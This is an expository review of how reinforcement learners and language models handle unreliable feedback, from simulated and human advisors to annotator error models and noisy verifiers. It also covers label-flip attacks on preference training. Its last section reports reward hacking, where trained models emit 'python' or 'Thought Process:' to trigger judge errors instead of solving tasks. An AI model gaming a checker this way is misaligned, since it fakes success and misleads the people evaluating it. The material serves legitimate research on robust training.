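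No algorithm can fully prevent the harm from false feedback. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that with false rewards, worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to the amount of corruption. Shi and colleagues proved the same for biased preferences.

A learner with a fixed dataset can also discard the comparisons that could do the most harm if they were false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do this for a method that trains language models directly on preferences. They score each comparison by how different its two answers are, which shows how much reversing the label would change the training. They then remove as many comparisons as they think could be false, starting with the highest scores. Reversing a label doesn't change the score,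 so the learner doesn't have to guess which labels have been reversed. If none have, the error from removing comparisons is at most proportional to the fraction removed. But the removed comparisons also have the most influence on training, so the learner may lose some of its most informative feedback.

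## Do simulated advisors make the same errors as people?

Most experiments on unreliable advice use a program instead of a person, largely because people are slow and expensive. A single learning curve in Griffith and colleagues' main test averages 500 runs of 300 games. A person labelling them would have to watch 150,000 games, and would know the task far better by the end. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) adds that people differ from one another and carry habits from one experiment to the next, which makes it hard to compare two algorithms fairly. A program starts every run in the same condition, and the experimenter can set its accuracy exactly.

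To build a simulated advisor, a researcher needs a solution to the task. This can be a person's list of the best action in every state, a policy that another program has learned, or a simple rule. For the mountain car, the rule is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. At each step, the advisor typically gives feedback with probability L, and that feedback agrees with the solution with probability C.

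An advisor built this way satisfies Advise's doubtful assumptions that errors are independent, that a single value of C applies throughout, and that labels arrive promptly. Its silence also carries no information, and it doesn't react to how well the learner is doing.

### People against an oracle in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues had people and a program, called the oracle, judge the same Pac-Man moves. The researchers recorded videos of their own games, playing until they won or died. The 26 volunteers played for five minutes, practised labelling on one video and then labelled two more, each from a different board. The oracle labelled the same two videos using a policy that always won. It labelled a move "right" if its policy would have made that move and "wrong" otherwise, but gave no label to moves it had not encountered while learning the policy.

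A learner with Ĉ = 0.7 then played 1,000 games with each set of labels. Q-learning always finds an optimal policy on these boards eventually, so the table gives the average score over all 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
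| People, told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's labels added 18 points on each board, while people's labels added 36 and 59. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to do better. They give margins of error of only about 1 and 4 points for people's labels, but they counted each person's 30 learning runs as separate evidence. If all the variation came from differences between people, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, and people's labels would still be ahead on both boards.

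People could approve of several ways to win, but the oracle recognised only one. The oracle had an accuracy of 1 because it was measured against its own policy. The same measure counted a person's praise for a different winning route as a mistake, even though the label helped the learner. Ranking advisors by C can therefore put them in the wrong order when a task has several good solutions. The oracle's labels were still useful because it was right in the most dangerous positions, where only one move would escape the ghost.

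This doesn't show that people are generally better advisors than programs. An oracle that approved every move with a near-best Q-value might well match human advisors. The learner also weighted the oracle's labels assuming they were right 70% of the time, and the experiment tested no other value.

### What silence means

The volunteers were silent on 30% of moves. The learner did better when it treated these silences as "right" labels, even with volunteers who had been told that silence meant criticism.

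One explanation is that people stay silent when they have no complaint. But Cederborg and colleagues also found that labelling every move in the videos "right" worked significantly better than labelling every move "wrong". The moves came from people who sometimes won, while a random policy almost always dies. A new learner therefore benefits from preferring any move in the videos to one it knows nothing about. Silence might have meant something else if the learner had chosen the moves itself.

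Labels were also less useful when people were told that silence meant approval, and on the second board those labels were no better than the oracle's. These people were told to press "c" only if they were sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so they probably left many reasonable moves without a "right" label.

A learner can instead estimate what silence means for each trainer. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, assume that a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, so 1 − ε corresponds to C. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. A trainer who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise criticises it. The probabilities of silence are then:

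P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the trainer mostly gives praise, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. This trainer is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so each silence divides the odds that the action is correct by about six. If the trainer mostly criticises and the two values are swapped, each silence multiplies the odds by about six. When μ₊ = μ₋, silence carries no information, as Advise assumes. Explicit labels affect the odds as they do in Advise.

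The SABL algorithm (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) needs the designer to supply μ₊ and μ₋. A second version, I-SABL, infers them during training. Once explicit labels have shown which action is correct in some states, the learner can see how often the trainer stays silent after correct and incorrect actions there. It uses expectation-maximisation to alternate between estimating the trainer's habits and choosing the action in each state with the highest score:

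score = α × Δ + β × (number of silences after the action)

Here α is the weight of an explicit label. The weight of a silence, β, is positive if the trainer seems to be silent more often after correct actions and negative if the reverse is true.

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with people who taught a virtual dog to chase rats arriving from different sides of the screen. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer usually praised correct actions and said nothing about incorrect ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both, and in six the trainer mostly just criticised. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is a common method. In later studies with paid online workers, 86% of the analysed sessions had frequent feedback of both kinds, and only 11% relied mainly on praise.

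I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Only 26 people finished training at least one learner in this comparison, and most had experience with dogs. The gain would probably be smaller with the online workers, who were silent less often.

Wrongly interpreting a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring it. The table shows how many steps a learner needed to identify the correct policy out of 192 in a grid world, with simulated trainers and ε = 0.05.

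| How the learner reads silence | Trainer mostly praises | Trainer mostly criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Infers its meaning (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| As no information | 153 | 191 |
| As criticism | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| As approval | Failed in most runs | 51 |

A designer who copied the Pac-Man rule and always treated silence as approval would therefore risk failure with the most common type of trainer among the dog owners.

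### Accuracy depends on the form of the advice

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had 20 students advise a learning agent on the mountain car task. Ten judged the car's last action with a "yes" or "no", and the other ten told it to accelerate left or right. All 20 had heard the optimal solution beforehand, and they had half a second to respond to each step unless they changed the speed.

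Action advice was almost twice as accurate as evaluative feedback, and its accuracy varied much less from person to person. The same group's stored-advice simulations used accuracies of 94.87% for action advice and 48.5% for evaluative feedback, a ratio that matches this trial. Random labelling could come close to 48.5%. If a third of the car's actions were optimal, a person who pressed "yes" at random 66% of the time would be right in 45% of cases.

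Since the students knew the solution, Bignold and colleagues suspect that late responses caused most of the errors. The best action for the mountain car is usually the same from one step to the next, so a late suggestion to go left is probably still correct, but a late "no" applies to a later action than the one the student meant, and that action may have been a good one. The pattern of errors supports this explanation. Wrong suggestions occurred mostly in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while wrong labels occurred everywhere.

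Loftin and colleagues measured much higher accuracy for the same kind of feedback. In their two volunteer studies, 8.5% of explicit labels were wrong, and in an online study 3.4% were. The dog in their task faced a new rat every two seconds. Trainers could easily see whether it had run to the correct side, and they could correct a label before the next rat. C therefore depends on the task and the interface as well as the person, so a designer can't safely reuse a value from one experiment in another.

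The students who suggested actions also gave advice for longer, on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). They advised on nearly twice the share of available steps, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count results as significant up to p = 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their comparisons.

*Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* compared similar forms of advice with 20 people and a real robot, which had to pour lemon juice and sugar into a bowl. People could veto the robot's next action in both modes. They could also suggest a different action in the first mode, or rate an action afterwards in the second. The robot typically reached 80% of the maximum reward after five or six attempts in either mode, compared with 111 for a simulated learner without help. These figures exclude one person in the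 first mode and two in the second whose robots never reached 80%. The rating mode took a median of 1,668 seconds, compared with 1,041 for the suggestion mode, because people often vetoed one action after another until the robot proposed the one they wanted.

Some people used the ratings in ways the algorithm wasn't designed for. One person rated correct actions negatively whenever the robot's first proposal had been wrong, and the robot learned badly as a result. Others rated how well the robot had gripped an object, but the algorithm treated the rating as feedback on the choice of action. A simulated advisor with random errors wouldn't reproduce either habit, and neither has much to do with how well the person understands the task.

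### Praise, encouragement and a moving standard

Students who gave evaluative feedback on the mountain car gave positive labels 66% of the time on average, and no student did so less than 57% of the time. Bignold and colleagues treat anything above 50% as a bias towards praise. A better comparison would be the share of actions that deserved praise, since a learner that acts well two-thirds of the time should receive positive labels about two-thirds of the time.

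People also give less feedback as training goes on. Cederborg and colleagues cite research showing that people stop praising an agent that seems to have learned the task, and Loftin and colleagues cite a study in which people gave more feedback again when the learner made mistakes. If a learner treats praise as reward, the value it assigns to good behaviour would fall just as it mastered the task. Advise avoids this problem because its label counts don't shrink when the advisor stops giving feedback.

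Feedback about future actions is harder for Advise to handle. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people used feedback to encourage the learner or to reward an action they expected it to take next. If someone gives positive feedback because Pac-Man seems about to turn away from a ghost, Advise credits the move before the turn. Thomaz and Breazeal reduced the problem by giving trainers a separate button for encouragement.

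MacGlashan and colleagues found in an online experiment that people's feedback depends on the learner's behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog made three walks. On the first two, depending on the participant's group, it crossed the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route or took the best route. On the third, it took the roundabout route for every group.

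Everyone saw the same first step in the third walk, but its median rating was +24 from people who had seen the dog cross the green squares, −23.5 from those who had seen only the roundabout route, and −18 from those who had seen the best route. By the definition of C, praising this step is an error because a better step was available. An advisor's measured accuracy can therefore change during training even if their understanding of the task stays the same.

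MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback follows the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the learner's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 10, 6 and 2. The middle action has an advantage of +4 if the learner always takes the worst action (V = 2), but −4 if it always takes the best (V = 10). The advantage of the best action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which would also explain why praise fades.

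Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback, f, directly as an estimate of the advantage. It adjusts the parameters of the policy, θ, as follows:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(s, a)

Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, in proportion to f. If feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve. A version for fast tasks applies feedback to actions from a few steps earlier, because people typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.

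The dog experiment supports only part of this model. When a dog always takes the roundabout route, the first step of that route has an advantage of zero, yet people rated that step clearly negative. They seem to have judged the dog partly by its past behaviour and partly by the best route they knew. COACH also has no parameter for accuracy, so it would learn from an inaccurate advisor as readily as from an accurate one.

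### Attempts at more realistic simulation

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* lists seven traits that a simulated advisor might need:

- accuracy
- availability
- delay
- a preference for praise or criticism
- the extent of its knowledge
- preconceptions about the learner and the task
- goals that drift over time

It recommends that the program do only what a real user would do, be capable of everything a real user might do, and vary as real users do, including occasional odd behaviour. But the example in the paper models only accuracy and availability, the same two traits that Griffith and colleagues used. The other five traits are harder to simulate because a designer first has to measure them in people.

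For preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built several imperfect teachers into their benchmark *B-Pref*. One teacher chooses according to the β model, and another reverses a fixed share of its answers. Others skip a comparison when both clips are poor, call two clips equal when their rewards are close, or give more weight to the end of a clip. With a discount of 0.9 per step, for example, this last teacher gives a reward ten steps before the end only 35% of the weight of the final reward. These teachers are more likely to make some mistakes on particular comparisons, but each answer is reversed or kept independently of the others, so *B-Pref* doesn't represent a teacher with a lasting misconception.

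Even a simulated advisor that makes no mistakes can lead a designer to the wrong choice. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, a learner continues to follow each suggestion for a set number of steps. When that number was five, the learner needed only the suggestions "down" and then "right" to complete a rescue task by the shortest route in every game. The researchers then used a program that knew the right move for every square but gave advice only 20% of the time, at random moments. With this advisor, following each suggestion for five steps led to a worse final policy than following it for one. The learner kept walking into walls while the program was silent, whereas a person would have noticed and said something.

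The researchers doubt that more elaborate programs would solve the problem, since people differ widely and a program can't reproduce their frustration. They may be too pessimistic about this failure, because a program that gave advice whenever the learner got stuck would probably have avoided it. However, the researchers needed some knowledge of how people behave to recognise the problem at all.

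Frustration and stubbornness are harder to simulate. In the multi-channel study, people also taught the robot to sort objects into boxes by weight, without being told the criterion. The simulated advisor chose boxes at random and accepted every objection the robot raised. Of the 20 real advisors, only eight accepted all of the robot's suggestions, six refused more than 60% of them, and one refused them all. Some people could therefore make the robot put objects in the wrong box even after it had learned the right answer. People also adapted, unlike the program. Their median number of instructions about boxes fell from 29 in the first round to 21 in the second, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

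### Which results hold up with people

The basic claim for policy shaping is the best supported. A learner using a rough guess of Ĉ = 0.7 learned faster with labels from 26 ordinary people than without them. But the boards were small, the game paused for every label, and the learner received all the labels before it started to play.

*Newtonian Action Advice* compared two methods both in simulation and with people, so its results can show whether simulation ranked them correctly. In simulation, a learner that took action advice did better with advice on 20% of steps than a policy-shaping learner did with feedback on 98%. When 24 people trained both, they gave each a similar number of inputs, but the action-advice learner earned more reward and frustrated them less. The comparison wasn't quite even, because software trained on film reviews had to classify each spoken comment to the policy-shaping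 learner as positive or negative, while the other learner only had to recognise four words.

Methods that estimate an advisor's accuracy during learning have been tested much less with people. I-SABL learned people's habits of silence, He and colleagues' algorithm learned their tolerance for near misses, and LUNAA learned from recordings of people with a misconception. The experiments that recovered C from "right" and "wrong" labels, weighted advisors by their agreement, or reversed hostile advice all used simulated advisors, most of which made independent errors. The measured relationship between accuracy and reward has the same limitation, because a person's errors may be concentrated in a few states, while a program's would be spread out.

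Researchers could test the independence assumption by showing people the same move twice. An advisor with fixed opinions would always repeat the first label, while one with C = 0.8 and independent errors would repeat it 68% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues came close to running this test when they had volunteers judge each video a second time, mirrored so that it looked new, but they also changed the instructions about silence. All 26 volunteers judged the same moves, so researchers could also use their labels to measure how often people make the same mistake, which matters for any method that relies on agreement between advisors. The published results include only the learners' scores.

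## How is annotator error modelled when language models are trained on preferences?

A language model can learn from preferences without any reward from its environment. An annotator, as this field usually calls the advisor, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is the β model of human choice with β = 1. If r is an answer's reward, then:

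P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Developers use these choices in two main ways. One is to fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and computes an answer's reward from the language model's own probabilities as β log(π(A)/π₀(A)), where π(A) is the probability of answer A under the model in training and π₀(A) is its probability under the starting model. Here β controls how closely the model has to stay to its starting point, not how reliably people choose.

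Neither DPO nor the standard reward model has a parameter for the annotator's accuracy. DPO minimises the loss ℓ(w, l) = −log σ(m), where w is the chosen answer, l is the rejected one, and m is the reward of w minus the reward of l. At m = 2 this loss is 0.13, and reversing the label raises it to ℓ(l, w) = 2.13.

### Flipped labels and close calls

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded preference is the true one reversed with probability ε, which is below one half. The probability that the record favours A is then:

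(1 − ε) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + ε × σ(r(B) − r(A))

So 1 − ε corresponds to C, and the formula has the same form as the one in Deep Policy Shaping. However, C measures agreement with the best action, while 1 − ε measures agreement with the choice the annotator would have recorded without the error. Under Bradley–Terry, that choice is sometimes the worse answer.

Bradley–Terry noise depends on how close the two answers are in reward, but the chance of a flipped label does not. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* compares the flip model with one that multiplies the reward difference by a trust value. The table shows how often an annotator picks the better answer under each model.

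| Difference in reward | Bradley–Terry alone | Trust of 0.5 | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 80% |

At a difference of 2, the two kinds of unreliable annotator look the same. Only easy comparisons distinguish them, because an annotator with low trust still gets most of those right, while one who presses the wrong key 20% of the time does so however obvious the answer is. A surprising label on an easy comparison should therefore have little effect on a model that allows for flips. Under Bradley–Terry alone, the same label has a probability of less than 1%, so it counts as strong evidence that the two answers are closer than they seemed.

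### Two corrected losses

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels by giving each one partial credit in both directions:

(1 − ε) × ℓ(w, l) + ε × ℓ(l, w)

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead, and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) × ℓ(w, l) − ε × ℓ(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 2, the conservative loss is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 2.13, or about 0.53. The robust loss is (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13)/0.6, or about −0.54.

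The negative loss on a correct label offsets the larger loss on a flipped one, so that the average equals the DPO loss on the true label. Here, the robust loss is −0.54 for the correct label and would have been 2.79 if the label had been flipped. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any margin and any ε below one half.

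The conservative DPO loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 − ε, which means a margin of 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Training with this loss reduces the margin if it goes above that value, whereas training with robust DPO always increases it. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the labelled answer.

| | Model agrees with the label (m = 2) | Model disagrees (m = −2) |
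|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Conservative, ε = 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Robust, ε = 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.21 |

Robust DPO updates the model more strongly on a flipped label than plain DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It also updates more strongly on correct labels, and relies on them to outweigh the flipped ones. This works when many similar comparisons share the same parameters, but a model large enough to memorise each comparison separately could learn the mistakes.

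Suppose there are enough similar comparisons, the true difference in reward is 2, and 20% of labels are flipped. The better answer is then labelled as preferred 73% of the time. Plain DPO learns a difference of 0.99, conservative DPO 0.56 and robust DPO 2. All three rank the answers correctly, which helps explain why plain DPO often works despite random flips. Conservative DPO is furthest from the true difference because the flips have already weakened the preference, and smoothing weakens it again. However, it limits how far the model can go in fitting individual labels.

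Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews positively. They used 10,000 comparisons and reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Plain DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the robust loss again did best (0.94), but the conservative loss (0.87) did better than the standard one (0.78).

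Correcting the average doesn't restore the lost information, so robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The same formula applies to a learner that misjudges its advisor's suggestions.

### The cost of a wrong ε

The theory assumes that the designer knows ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning it on held-out data. In the example above, where the true ε is 0.2 and the true difference is 2, a wrong value has these effects:

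| Assumed ε | Difference learned, conservative | Difference learned, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 3.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | Grows without limit |

With robust DPO, it is safer to assume too few errors than too many. If 30% of labels were flipped, even a unanimous true preference could produce only 70% agreement. Agreement in the data is 73%, so under that assumption the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With Advise, it was safer to assume too many errors, because underestimating accuracy only made the learner slow. The difference arises because Advise uses the assumed accuracy to weight each label, while robust DPO uses it to undo the weakening of the preference attributed to errors.

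Results on preference data with no added noise are mixed. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers from Anthropic, Chowdhury and colleagues assumed ε = 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. But in *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that robust DPO won only 37.3% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B, while plain DPO won 40.8%. Using a single ε assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be mislabelled, but real errors probably aren't spread so evenly.

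### How much do annotators disagree?

Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. Datasets in which several people judge the same pair show inconsistency more directly, but few are public. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) analysed only the helpfulness ratings from two of them. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, including some domain experts. HelpSteer2's disagreement set has 11,824 comparisons, with up to six annotations each.

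A simple vote left about 12% of comparisons tied in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. When Huang and colleagues weighted the votes by each annotator's estimated reliability, ties rose to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. At least one in six MultiPref comparisons and one in five HelpSteer2 comparisons therefore had a winner under the simple vote but were tied under the weighted one.

The average reliability was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. These figures average an annotator's accuracy over three possible truths (A is better, B is better, or a tie), so they aren't values of C. Someone who always answered "tie" would score 0.33. The lowest scores in MultiPref, below 0.4, came mostly from people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position on the list of annotations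 as one person. Each of its scores, which range from 0.479 to 0.699, may therefore combine several people.

Cao and colleagues estimated reliability for the same 227 MultiPref annotators and found most of them close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. Their method probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, because it has no category for ties and compares each annotator with a model that is learning from those same annotations. Reliability estimates depend on the standard annotators are compared with, and neither study had an independent one.

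### Disagreement without error

Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. If two answers differ in reward by 1, two annotators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with no flipped labels, will disagree 39% of the time.

Annotators may also want different things. Suppose 60% prefer short answers, 40% prefer detailed ones, and each person always chooses accordingly. Two annotators picked at random would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. More labels would average out random errors, but here they would only give a more precise estimate of the split. A method that assumes one true preference would learn that short answers are better and rate the other 40% of annotators as unreliable, although every label accurately reflects its annotator's preference.

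Shi and colleagues explicitly separate these two problems. Their analysis measures every source against a single ideal judge and counts any lasting difference as imperfection. They contrast this with work that treats the differences as reflecting several valid goals, for example by trying to serve the worst-off group or personalising the model. Huang and colleagues take a middle position, describing the inferred preference as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. But their method drops inferred ties and gives disputed comparisons less weight, so the model learns least about the questions that divide people.

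A designer could partly separate the causes by asking the same people the same question again. Someone who slipped or found the choice close will often change their answer, while someone with different tastes will repeat it. Someone with a factual misconception will also repeat their answer, so telling misconceptions from differences in taste takes a question with a checkable answer.

### Estimating reliability during training

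RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' method, replaces the single ε with a reliability, η, for each annotator and estimates it by expectation-maximisation. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability p of being better, the probability that the label is correct is:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

RE-PO trains the model with w as a soft label and moves each annotator's η towards the average w of that annotator's labels. Yamagata and colleagues estimated C in a similar way, but they used the learner's Q-values, whereas RE-PO uses the language model's preferences.

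If η = 0.9 and the model gives the chosen answer only a 5% chance of being better, w is 0.32. The push towards the label is w − p, or 0.27, compared with 0.95 in plain DPO. A single training step moves the model away from the label only if η is below 0.5, although Cao and colleagues describe a very low w as reversing the direction of training. When η is above 0.5, w is always higher than p, so training still moves the model weakly towards a label that looks wrong.

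Some of the labels that RE-PO rated as unlikely to be correct look plainly wrong. One prompt asked for a single number giving the topic of a text. Both responses began with the correct number, but the one labelled as better continued with a series of made-up, unrelated problems and answers to them. RE-PO gave that label a 3.7% chance of being correct.

Cao and colleagues measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The table shows win rates corrected for answer length. The first four rows use data without annotator identities, so RE-PO estimated one η for the whole dataset. IPO and SimPO are variants of DPO with different losses.

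| Method and data | Model | Standard | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | Llama-3-8B | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| DPO, MultiPref annotators | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| DPO, MultiPref annotators | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

Simple label smoothing did better than RE-PO in one of these cases, reaching 48.1% with SimPO. The largest gain, 7 points, depended on starting η at 0.9, which gave 35.5%. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%, a gain of 2 to 3 points.

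The estimate of η has the same circularity as Yamagata and colleagues' estimate of C. Cao and colleagues prove that it converges to the true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already exactly right. In a test with a small Qwen model and artificially flipped labels, the estimates stayed close to the true values, both for one annotator and for two annotators of different reliability. However, the labels were flipped at random. Cao and colleagues also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat incorrect labels as reliable.

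Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, avoids this dependence by estimating annotators' reliability before training, from their answers alone, using Dawid and Skene's procedure. Each annotator gets a three-by-three table giving the probability of each answer for each possible true preference, so the method can detect annotators who often say "tie" to avoid choosing. RGPO then trains on the inferred preferences and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The weighting is gentle, since a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators still gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous vote when the scaling constant λ is 1.

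On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of DPO with Llama-3-8B from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gain there was with SimPO and Qwen2.5-7B, from 73.1% to 80.1%. On HelpSteer2, SimPO without RGPO cut Llama-3-8B's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% before preference training to 12.3%. Adding RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before preference training. A few scores fell slightly with RGPO. For example, DPO with Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

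Most of the benefit came from inferring better labels. For DPO with Llama-3-8B, the agreement weights alone gave 35.8%, almost no improvement, while the reliability estimates alone gave 37.5%. Discarding the comparisons in which annotators reported the least confidence gave 36.1%, so stated confidence was again a weaker guide than estimated accuracy.

### Automated judges as noisy advisors

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the annotator with a program that checks the answer, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program, which may compare the answer with a key, run tests or query another language model, is still a fallible advisor. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3.

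A single accuracy figure describes such judges poorly because they tend to err in one direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on one set of mathematics problems a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

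If e₊ is the share of correct answers the judge rejects and e₋ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, the strength of the signal is J = 1 − e₊ − e₋. J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. When the two error rates are equal, J equals 2C − 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the sign of J matters in the same way as whether C is above or below 0.5. In its analysis, correct reasoning spreads through the model's answers when J is positive, and wrong reasoning spreads when J is negative.

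The standard correction goes back to work on perturbed rewards by Wang and colleagues in 2020. According to Sumyk and Kosovan, Wang and colleagues tabulated the probability of each observed reward given each true one, then used the table to construct a substitute reward that equals the true reward on average. For a yes/no verdict, the substitute is (1 − e₋)/J for acceptance and −e₋/J for rejection, which is the corrected reward Sumyk and Kosovan used for their computer-use agents. If both error rates equal ε, these values become (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and −ε/(1 − 2ε), the same coefficients that robust DPO gives to a label and its reverse.

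Before training, those agents completed 8.4% of tasks on macOS, 33.1% on Windows and 28.3% on Linux. Training with uncorrected verdicts raised these rates by 6.5, 2.6 and 13.5 points respectively, and correcting the verdicts raised all three further.

The correction probably helped by making the updates during training a better size. If errors depend only on whether the task succeeded, the average uncorrected verdict is e₋ + J × success rate, which is already highest for the agent that succeeds most often. The correction therefore changes the scale of the rewards but not which agent is best.

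Group relative policy optimisation, the most common algorithm for language models, samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This step cancels any earlier shift or change of scale in the rewards, so corrections have to come after it.

Cai and colleagues offer two corrections. The backward correction uses the substitute reward, requires both error rates, and becomes unstable as J approaches zero. The forward correction requires only e₊. It gives accepted answers a weight of e₊ and rejected ones a weight of e₊ − 1. A correct answer then gets an average weight of zero and a wrong one gets −J, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers, and e₋ affects only how strongly. The method estimates e₊ during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

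Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when Cai and colleagues made a checker reject correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the correction gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward.

### Errors that the correction misses

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that these corrections assume independent errors at known rates. Its wrong answer keys were built from the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. In another study in the survey, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by less than 4 points, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so tolerance of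 random errors also depends on the model.

One overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups of questions. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) notes that a checker can reject correct answers at different rates in Japanese, English and Chinese, so one correction can't fit all three.

The worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a test on arithmetic problems in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to produce the word instead of the solution. In another study, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with phrases typical of careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". A judge with a low error rate on ordinary answers can therefore become useless once the model learns to trigger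 its errors. Human annotators who label a fixed dataset can't be exploited in this way, but a reward model trained on their labels can.

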